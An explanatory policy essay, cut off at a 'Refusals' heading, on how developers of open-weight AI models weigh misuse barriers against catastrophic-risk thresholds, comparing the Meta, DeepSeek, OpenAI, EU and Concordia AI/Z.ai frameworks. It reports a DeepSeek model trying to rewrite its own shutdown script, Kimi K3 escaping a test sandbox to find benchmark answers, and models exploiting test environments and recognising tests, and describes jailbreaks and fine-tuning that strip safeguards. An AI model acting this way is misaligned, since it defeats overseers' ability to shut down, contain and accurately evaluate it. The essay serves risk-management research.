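# Open-weight release and catastrophic-risk thresholds: counting the barriers that exist now or those that will remain

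## What a release threshold measures and which barriers it can count

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run, copy and alter the model. Many developers of advanced AI have also adopted catastrophic-risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it. Before publishing weights, such a developer has to judge whether the model is below its threshold. That depends partly on the obstacles to misuse. Some of these disappear on release, and others may disappear later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

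### One score, two decisions

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai had to make this judgement about GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws in software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

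The score was the same for both decisions, but Z.ai could monitor how a partner used the hosted model and cut off its access. It would be unable to do either with someone who downloaded the weights two weeks later, as it acknowledged when it announced the delay. A developer can therefore consistently approve hosted access and refuse to publish the weights on the same test result.

Anthropic had made a different choice that spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In the study's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.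 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment of GLM-5.3 deserves some caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They reason that more kinds of people can access a downloadable model, and that it will run in unsupervised settings.

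### What goes into a threshold

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer deployed the model without further safeguards. If a model crosses that threshold, an acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the developer may deploy it with the safeguards in place. That decision takes into account the model's capability, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand harm.

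Obstacles to misuse therefore enter the deployment judgement explicitly. They also affect the capability threshold, less visibly, through the threat model, which describes who might use a model to cause a catastrophe, what steps they would take, and what stands in their way. In a scenario about biological weapons, the Forum cites doctoral-level proficiency in biology as one enabling capability. Setting a warning threshold there makes sense if the attacker lacks expertise, but the same proficiency adds much less if the attacker already has the expertise and lacks a laboratory. The threshold therefore reflects assumptions about the world at the time it was set, even though it appears to describe only the model.

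Developers often describe the attacker they have in mind only vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they specify the attacker before testing, under six headings: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The developer of a hosted model can try to keep some attackers out, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools to teams with resources like the developer's own.

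A model's capability can also change. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), usually for far less than the original training cost. They can also build a scaffold around it, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the greatest capability that a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning. They accept that evaluators can judge a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, with its monitoring and other protections switched on.

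### Three kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything that makes a step towards catastrophe harder. Its location determines who can remove it and who can restore it.

| Where the barrier sits | Examples | Who can remove it after release | Can the developer restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | Input filters, usage monitoring, account bans | Anyone who runs a downloaded copy | Only for people who use the developer's own service |
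| The weights | Refusals, missing knowledge | Anyone able to retrain or edit the model, and anyone who downloads the altered copy | Only in a new version, which nobody has to adopt |
| The world | Skill, materials, laboratories, computing power, patched software | Attackers who acquire what they lacked, or suppliers and system owners who lower their guard | No, though governments, suppliers and software maintainers may |

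Protections in the developer's service do not apply to copies of the weights that others run. The host of a closed model can update its filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the model down, as Zhang notes. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can switch it off with no effort, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Such a filter still helps to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. Customers have sometimes overridden a closed model's guardrails through fine-tuning services sold by its developer, but the developer can close those services.

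Barriers built into the weights are released with the model, but some are easier to overcome than others. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to get around because the model never learns that material, although a user can still supply it through documents or a search tool. Most people who download a model could not remove its refusals themselves, but one competent team can do so and upload the result for everyone else. The typical user's skill is therefore a poor guide to how long refusals will last.

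Some obstacles to misuse exist independently of the developer. One is computing power. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the cost of running and fine-tuning them to confine the risk mainly to well-resourced actors. In biology, an attacker may need materials from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. In computer security, the obstacle is often a repair that somebody has already made, and models can help by finding flaws to fix. Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. Attackers could exploit each flaw until maintainers fix it and owners install the fix. A period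 of vetted access can therefore give defenders time to make repairs before attackers get the same tool.

### What release makes permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since been downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues observe that if evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI would have had no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already held.

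An open-weight release is permanent because copies remain on private machines and other sites even if the original download page is taken down. The developer cannot withdraw access from a particular user, and usually does not know who the users are. Nor can it fix a flaw in every copy at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can only offer an update and hope that people install it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers who build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any weakness to adversarial attack. A developer that keeps a model closed today can still release it next year, but it cannot undo a release, so waiting can be valuable in itself.

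Much can still change after release, mostly through other people's actions. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, though a determined one can look for a copy elsewhere. Governments can go further. A Tech Policy Press article in favour of extending US risk reviews to open-weight models notes that most users depend on a site such as Hugging Face or on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these. For offshore facilities, the article relies instead on cooperation with China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

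Licences are a weaker barrier because they achieve little without enforcement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when somebody uploads an altered version of a model. Defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders and planning responses to cyberattacks, are more promising because they apply to every copy, including those the developer can no longer track. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm.

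### Present barriers or remaining barriers

A developer deciding whether to release a model can count these barriers in two ways. A present-barriers test includes those in place on release day, while a remaining-barriers test includes only those the developer expects to last while the released copies are in use.

Suppose a large model is good at finding software flaws. On release day it refuses malicious requests, it needs expensive hardware, and maintainers have patched the flaws that early testers reported. Under the present-barriers test, all three barriers count at whatever strength the developer measures. Under the remaining-barriers test, the refusals count for almost nothing, since somebody will probably train them away, and the hardware counts only for as long as its cost is likely to keep attackers out. The patches keep most of their value on machines whose owners have installed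 them. The present-barriers test can also be strict, because a safeguard that fails most of the time, as GLM-5.3's did in Anthropic's tests, counts for little even on release day.

A threshold can allow for future change in one part of an assessment but not in another. Tse and colleagues assess capability by asking what a well-resourced actor could turn the model into after release, but they judge society's resilience "at the time of release". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also uses present-barrier wording when it proposes tiered assessments of whether developers can release a model safely "under current conditions".

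Supporters of the present-barriers test can argue that it ties a decision to things people can check. Evaluators can attack a safeguard, price the hardware and ask whether suppliers screen their orders. Any claim about barriers three years from now is a forecast, and the Frontier Model Forum warns developers against "becoming overly speculative" about routes to harm. A demand for lasting assurance may also be impossible to meet. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in testimony that Zhang quotes, that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a developer had to prove that every barrier would hold for years, it might never publish a capable model, and people would lose the benefits of open weights. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, hospitals and firms can use open models while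 keeping sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Open weights can also help defenders investigate attacks. According to Axios, Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails prevented US frontier models from helping.

The argument for the remaining-barriers test is that people have a released model for as long as copies exist, so an assessment of release day covers only the start of the exposure. A developer that counts refusals it expects others to strip within weeks is relying on protection that most users of the model will never encounter. Late evidence of danger is also much less useful once the weights are out, because a developer can restrict a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than it thought but cannot recall an open one. Özcan and colleagues argue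 on these grounds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. People on this side can accept Krueger's point about the limits of testing and still draw the opposite conclusion, that the less a test can rule out, the more a developer should hesitate to rely on barriers it cannot rebuild.

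## What developers' frameworks and public rules now count

Developers seldom state in their safety frameworks how long a barrier must last before they will count it. Readers have to infer this from whether the developer compares a model with the tools people have today, whether its testers retrain the model as an attacker would, and whether it counts safeguards that a downloader can remove. The same developer often considers the future on one of these points and only the present on another. Five texts bear most directly on open weights at the end of 2026. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI each wrote one for their own models. The European Union's code of practice applies to the companies that sign it, and Concordia AI and Z.ai offer their framework to open-weight developers in general.

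### Meta's "net new" criterion

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached its second version in April 2026. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta tests a model before adding safeguards and rates its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. It can deploy a model rated high only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Publishing weights, which Meta calls an open release, is one of the five kinds of deployment in its glossary.

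Meta decides which catastrophic outcomes to include before it tests anything. Each outcome must have a plausible causal path, involve harm on a catastrophic scale, and have effects that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that it "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI. The description can specify a scale, a type of attacker or a cost, so a familiar kind of attack still qualifies if AI would make it much cheaper or put it within reach of less skilled people.

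The word "currently" ties this criterion to present conditions. For example, a small gang might use AI to run long, personalised scams against thousands of people at once. If that would otherwise need a large staff today, the outcome is net new. If ordinary software later automated the same work, the gang would not need general-purpose AI, and the outcome would fail the criterion. Meta may remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria. It could therefore remove a catastrophe from the framework because a barrier fell for reasons unrelated to AI, even if released models still made that catastrophe easier to cause.

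Meta uses the criterion only to decide which outcomes to consider. Because the comparison excludes all general-purpose AI, Meta cannot use it to discount a model on the grounds that a rival has released a similar one. Meta uses a different baseline to measure how much a model helps. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model while a control group has only existing resources, which Meta defines to include existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. The control group therefore gets stronger as other developers release better models, so the same model will show less uplift next year than it does now.

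Meta also relies on an outside barrier to explain why it has not yet set thresholds for nuclear and radiological risks. It says the strong bottleneck for nuclear risk is access to materials, which an AI model cannot provide, rather than expert information. Governments have controlled nuclear material for decades, so a test that counts only barriers that will remain might well allow the same conclusion. Meta does not estimate how long the bottleneck will last, but it plans to keep consulting experts about whether to test for these risks.

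### Tools, costs and retraining

Meta assumes a more capable attacker for an open release than for a hosted one. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send requests and who use the best available jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get around a model's refusals). For open weights, it also considers adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta is thinking of publishing the weights, its testers train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. When testing the model as an agent, they give it a scaffold suited to the task and let it work until its context is full or its results stop improving.

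Meta's capability tests follow the remaining-barriers approach on refusals, since the testers do not treat a model as harmless just because it declines to help. Meta looks less far ahead on tools. It prepares the model for testing to account for "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem", which leaves out better scaffolds written later. Intensive training and a good scaffold may cover some later improvement, but Meta makes no separate allowance for it.

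Meta's cybersecurity tests begin with simple exercises, such as breaking into one lightly defended machine or solving a self-contained puzzle. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. For an open release, Meta also runs this check after fine-tuning. A model that reaches 75% in any category receives a provisional high rating, and Meta holds back that deployment until it has run more realistic tests. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completely broke into a corporate-scale test network without setting off any alerts from standard defences.

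Those standard defences are a barrier outside the model, and Meta has to choose a version of them to test against. If companies later improved their defences, or let them fall behind, the same weights would pose a different risk from the one Meta measured. A similar point applies to another of Meta's cyber scenarios, which concerns previously unknown flaws in "current popular software".

Meta also allows its assessors to count other obstacles outside the model. They "may take into account" an attacker's costs and ability to overcome barriers such as access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. An assessor could consider whether an attacker will be able to afford the hardware in two years, or only its price on release day. Meta requires neither, so a barrier can count at its present strength even if everyone expects it to weaken.

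When Meta tests the safeguards of a model that it does not plan to release openly, it takes account of the model's narrower availability and the security measures that prevent unauthorised access. It cannot count these factors for an open release. Nor could it usefully count rate limits, identity checks or abuse monitoring, because under its cyber rules, testers include only the protections available in the deployment they are assessing.

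### Whether Meta's refusal rates apply to open weights

Meta gives its most precise numbers for safeguards in biology. Before external deployment, any model rated above moderate must show that it refuses reliably. Meta's example is BioTIER, a test that includes information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against all the attacks in a typical set, which allows unsafe answers to as many as 60% of requests under attack.

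As written, these criteria apply to open weights. Meta attaches them to external deployment, defines deployment in its glossary to include the release of weights, and makes no exception for open releases anywhere in the document. Meta also notes in the glossary that some requirements apply only to certain kinds of deployment. Its example is the rules for controlled deployments (trials with a small share of a product's users), which it labels where they occur.

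It is less clear which version of the model has to pass. If Meta tests the weights as it plans to publish them, the result would hold only until somebody trained the refusals away. Meta could instead test the model after fine-tuning it as an attacker would, but few models would pass, and Meta would then need some other safeguard before publishing a model with a high biological rating.

Several clauses in Meta's framework favour the stricter reading, which counts only the barriers that will remain. Meta requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the way it releases the model, and for open weights it names continued training as one such attack. It may raise the refusal thresholds where the deployment creates more risk. Once a model reaches one of Meta's operational thresholds, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". Taken literally, this commits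 Meta to the stricter reading, because the lifecycle includes downloaded copies, on which Meta cannot maintain mitigations. But Meta does not define the lifecycle, and its refusal criteria refer to "typical adversarial attacks" without mentioning retraining. An assessor could cite that phrase to justify relying on the published model's refusals.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

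Since the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta has replaced the narrower "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard for a high or critical rating, according to the change log. It defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in an outcome, and a substantially contributing model as a material factor.

One objection to the older wording is that attackers usually face several barriers at once. Suppose a group lacks both expertise and a laboratory, and a model supplies the expertise. Under that wording, the model does not enable the attack, because the group still has no laboratory. A developer could therefore publish the weights, and if laboratory work became easier two years later, the group would already have the expertise. The newer standard can apply to this model on release day, since supplying the expertise may be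 a material contribution whether or not the group has a laboratory. Meta therefore has less need to forecast how long outside barriers will last.

Uniqueness also depends on what else is available. If two developers had models that could each give the same help, neither model would be uniquely responsible, and each developer could cite the other's model as evidence. Meta's original definition of frontier AI had a similar gap, because it covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The 2026 definition also covers models likely to equal one that Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

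In the same revision, Meta relaxed the consequences of a rating. The response to a high rating changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models may cross the thresholds under the revision, but crossing one no longer rules out release. This may be a reasonable exchange for a hosted model, but for open weights it depends on finding mitigations that still work after the weights are published, and therefore on how Meta resolves the ambiguity in its refusal criteria.

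One part of the critical tier still uses the phrase "uniquely enable". It covers a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". Because the rating depends on that context, the same model could be critical for open release and high for hosted use.

### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its Transparency Center website. The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Hosted services and downloadable weights now need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so clearing a model for DeepSeek's website does not automatically clear its weights for release. DeepSeek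 reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the policy summary.

Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the safety filters that it runs on its servers. An evaluation by Concordia AI in late November had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The lower rate applies to the hosted service, which people who download the weights do not use.

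DeepSeek had commissioned that evaluation itself, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed account of the policy by 程 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek's evaluators must establish what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the model's release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last step matters for open weights because it stops DeepSeek from crediting a downloadable model with protections that exist only on DeepSeek's servers.

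DeepSeek's test, which turns off the filters, is weaker than Meta's, which retrains the model. Any refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights remain in place, so a model could look safe in the test and become dangerous after somebody fine-tunes it. In this respect, DeepSeek's test corresponds to an attacker who downloads the model and runs it unchanged.

DeepSeek decides how much scrutiny a model gets by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that the company assigns one of three tiers separately in each area of risk. A model with a middling overall ranking can therefore fall into the top tier for cyberattacks.

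| Tier | The model's capability in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, a test without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
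| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek draws on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for its categories. An L1 model needs no red-line analysis, so its assessment rests largely on the comparison with existing open models. Those reference models will change as other developers release new ones, so a capability that would put a model in L2 today could put it in L1 after a competitor releases a strong open model.

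For L2 models, DeepSeek comes closest to the remaining-barriers test. According to 程, it must apply its mitigations strictly and give priority to measures that still work after release. None of Meta's clauses states that preference so directly. Because this is only a preference, DeepSeek can still count a safeguard that will not last. It also does not specify how long the preferred measures must work or what kind of attack they must survive.

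Only some of the measures that DeepSeek lists affect downloaded copies of its models. It filters its training data and trains the finished model to behave safely, which affects every copy, at least until somebody alters it, but its service filters do not affect downloaded copies. For open releases, it adds model cards, technical reports where appropriate, and licence and usage terms that cover the four areas of risk. After publication, it follows research and public reports about the model and takes feedback through a contact channel. Those steps can warn people about a danger, but they do not make a copy harder to misuse. ChinaTechNews noted that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which in its standard form sets no limits on use.

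If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. Removing a capability could create a barrier that remains after release, as long as fine-tuning cannot easily restore it.

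### What DeepSeek leaves unquantified

DeepSeek will publish an L3 model's weights only if it finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and records that finding internally. The margin is a deliberate gap that allows for error and change, so in principle it could cover much of what the remaining-barriers test considers, including better fine-tuning methods, cheaper hardware and new tools. DeepSeek does not say how large the gap is or which changes it must allow for. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses for top-tier models, as ChinaTechNews reported. 程 describes quantifying the margin as a problem that the whole industry still has to solve.

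DeepSeek's assessors have to record much of the information needed for a margin. For each harm, they record its severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and how much the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. Outsiders will see only part of this. DeepSeek has committed to a statement in each model card that confirms the assessment, summarises the results and explains the decision to release. Readers could learn from it that DeepSeek found an adequate margin without learning how large it was or which future changes the assessors considered.

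The quality of the judgement therefore depends heavily on who makes it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the financial news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) writes that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases. 刘 cautions that it is unclear whether companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A number in the policy would at least have let outsiders notice if DeepSeek later changed it.

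### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires OpenAI to reassess a model it has previously only hosted if it releases the weights and its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This has much the same result as DeepSeek's separate approvals, although OpenAI has no separate thresholds for open weights.

OpenAI's evaluators aim to estimate everything the adversary in their threat model could get out of a model, including with the best available tools and scaffolds. That adversary may be limited to prompts if the model is hosted, but it makes sense to assume fine-tuning as well if the weights are open. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under this assumption before releasing the weights in August 2025. As in Meta's framework, the evaluators assume that refusals can fail, but they test with the tools available at the time.

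OpenAI sets its high threshold for biology by asking whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, OpenAI's assessors do not treat barriers that later AI models have weakened as the new baseline, and a new model cannot appear harmless merely because people already have others like it. The fixed baseline does not show whether barriers will last.

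Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI can therefore require less protection because a barrier has already fallen, but it sets out no matching procedure for assessing whether a barrier that exists now will fall after it has published a model.

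### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. An open licence does not exempt them. Tse and colleagues summarise the duties of open-licence providers as evaluating the model, running adversarial tests, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

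The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning, and it requires providers to take into account how they release and distribute the model. A provider could hardly argue under this clause that a filter on its own servers protects a downloaded copy. The model's refusals would count as safeguards only to the extent that they withstood the attacks that releasing the weights makes possible.

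Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and here the Code is more specific than DeepSeek's policy. The margin must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. Examples include gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything a model could do, and people circumventing or disabling safeguards. A provider that considered only the barriers that exist on release day would have trouble meeting this requirement. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, so two providers could comply while assuming very different amounts of later improvement.

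A provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must generally update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. A provider cannot recall downloaded copies if one of those conditions occurs, so identifying them is most useful before publication.

Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, but this doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. An attacker would gain little from stealing such a model, since they could download the more capable one. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who later modifies a model can become its provider under the EU rules if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators can then hold that person accountable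 for a dangerous new version, if they can identify them.

### The November 2026 open-weight framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the only one of the five written specifically for open weights. In it, Tse and colleagues set a threshold by weighing four things: the environment in which people will use the model, the people or failures that could cause harm, the model's dangerous capabilities, and society's ability to withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. They intend this as a single overall judgement and do not assign numbers to the parts.

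The framework divides potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users leave the weights as they are and rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single computing node. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. The best-equipped actors have data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own. The framework uses this last group as the standard for judging capability, which is the most demanding assumption in the five documents.

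The assessment then places the release in a green, yellow or red zone. A model is green only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the published version and for versions others might make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. For a yellow model, developers should consider a staged release or access for vetted researchers instead of immediate publication. A red model stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. If a published model turns out to be red, the only responses in the framework are measures outside the model itself, such as action by hosting sites.

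Tse and colleagues apply the remaining-barriers test most clearly to safeguards. Their estimate of remaining risk depends on whether safety training will survive further training, and they want developers to concentrate on protections that take effect before release or keep working after it. Because nobody can yet measure well how durable safeguards are, they expect estimates for open models to be less certain and want developers to report that uncertainty. But they judge society's resilience as it stands at release. A developer could therefore assume that further training will remove the model's refusals while counting present DNA screening or software defences at full strength. Developers should also periodically review whether trends in capability have shifted the right threshold, though a review can only change the decision on the next model.

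The framework leaves out loss of control because its authors see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. Meta similarly considers the risk about as likely under any form of deployment. The shutdown test on DeepSeek's model is some evidence to the contrary, because the behaviour was more than three times as common without the filters, which a downloaded copy lacks. This is one behaviour in a test, so it does not show that open release would lead to a catastrophe, but it supports DeepSeek's decision to test for loss of control before publishing weights.

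### How far ahead the texts look

None of the five documents specifies how long barriers must hold on released copies. The closest provision is Meta's commitment to review its framework at least every twelve months and consider whether it is adequate for development, deployment and use "currently and for the next 12 months". That period applies to the framework as a whole, so a model released at the end of it could remain in use for years afterwards. Meta also promises to update its published risk report on a model when circumstances materially change its assessment. Like the EU's six-monthly updates, this would not affect copies already in use.

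The documents differ more in what they assume about attackers. A developer that assumes an attacker can retrain the model has already discounted the barrier most likely to fall soon after release. The developer may still rely on hardware costs, laboratory access and other people's defences as barriers, and all five documents allow it to assess these largely as they are now.

| Document | Barriers that can count | Assumed attacker for open weights | Period covered |
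|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Safeguards that withstand realistic attacks; refusal rates, with no statement of whether to test them after retraining; optionally, costs, computing power, materials and laboratories | Someone who can continue training the model and use current tools | No period for a release; a 12-month outlook for the framework |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Mitigations, with priority for those that work after release; a recorded but unquantified margin for L3 | At least someone who runs the model without service filters | None stated; reference models change as others release new ones |
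| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards suited to the form of release; OpenAI may require less if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | The adversary in the threat model, using the best available tools | None stated; a fixed 2021 baseline for biology |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Safeguards that withstand attack under the chosen form of release, with a margin for later change | Someone who can jailbreak or fine-tune the model | No period for released copies; updates at least every six months for the most capable models |
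| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Safeguards that survive further training; society's resilience at the time of release | Four groups, up to actors with resources comparable to the developer's | None stated; periodic review of thresholds for later releases |

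## Which safeguards disappear after release and which can last

Of the safeguards researchers have tested, keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable once the weights are released. It works much less well when an attacker can find that material elsewhere.

### Filters and monitoring

A downloaded copy runs without the host's filters and monitoring. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much such protections matter. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance, but could not revise or veto the findings. The testers queried the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and did not retrain it. They covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

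The shutdown test results, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, because it often seemed to recognise this kind of test as a test.

Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails also improved its resistance to these attacks, by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A downloaded copy therefore loses the most protection in biology, which, along with cyberattacks, was one of Concordia AI's two main concerns about misuse.

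People who run their own copies can add their own guardrails, as a hospital offering an open model to its staff may well do. Concordia AI found that a model with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models it tested. But an attacker has no reason to add guardrails, so a judgement about catastrophic misuse should give no weight to the host's safeguards on downloaded copies.

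### Tools that a host can withhold

A host also controls what its model can do besides write text. It can stop the model from browsing the web, running code or using specialist software, and it can make exceptions for customers it trusts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the provider of a closed model could train it without dangerous biological knowledge, then let it consult a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. With open weights, anyone who has similar documents can give them to the model, and anyone can give it a browser or a computer to run code on.

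Giving a model a search engine may add little danger, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, because a person could use one without the model. The ability to run code can matter more, because a model that can try an attack, read the error message and try again may finish work that its user could not do alone.

Evaluators therefore need to test an open model with the tools an attacker could connect. UK and US government evaluators did this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by having it attack a simulated corporate network. A complete attack took 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the US models most capable of cyberattacks reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

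Restrictions on tools can fail even when the person running the model wants them to work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, to look up a benchmark's answers online. DeepSeek's model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in Concordia AI's test environment instead of solving the problems. Everyone who runs a downloaded copy has to secure their own sandbox.

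An attacker may still lack a tool that someone else controls, such as specialist software that a supplier sells only to customers it has checked. A developer can count this as a barrier outside the model for as long as the supplier keeps checking its customers.

### Refusals

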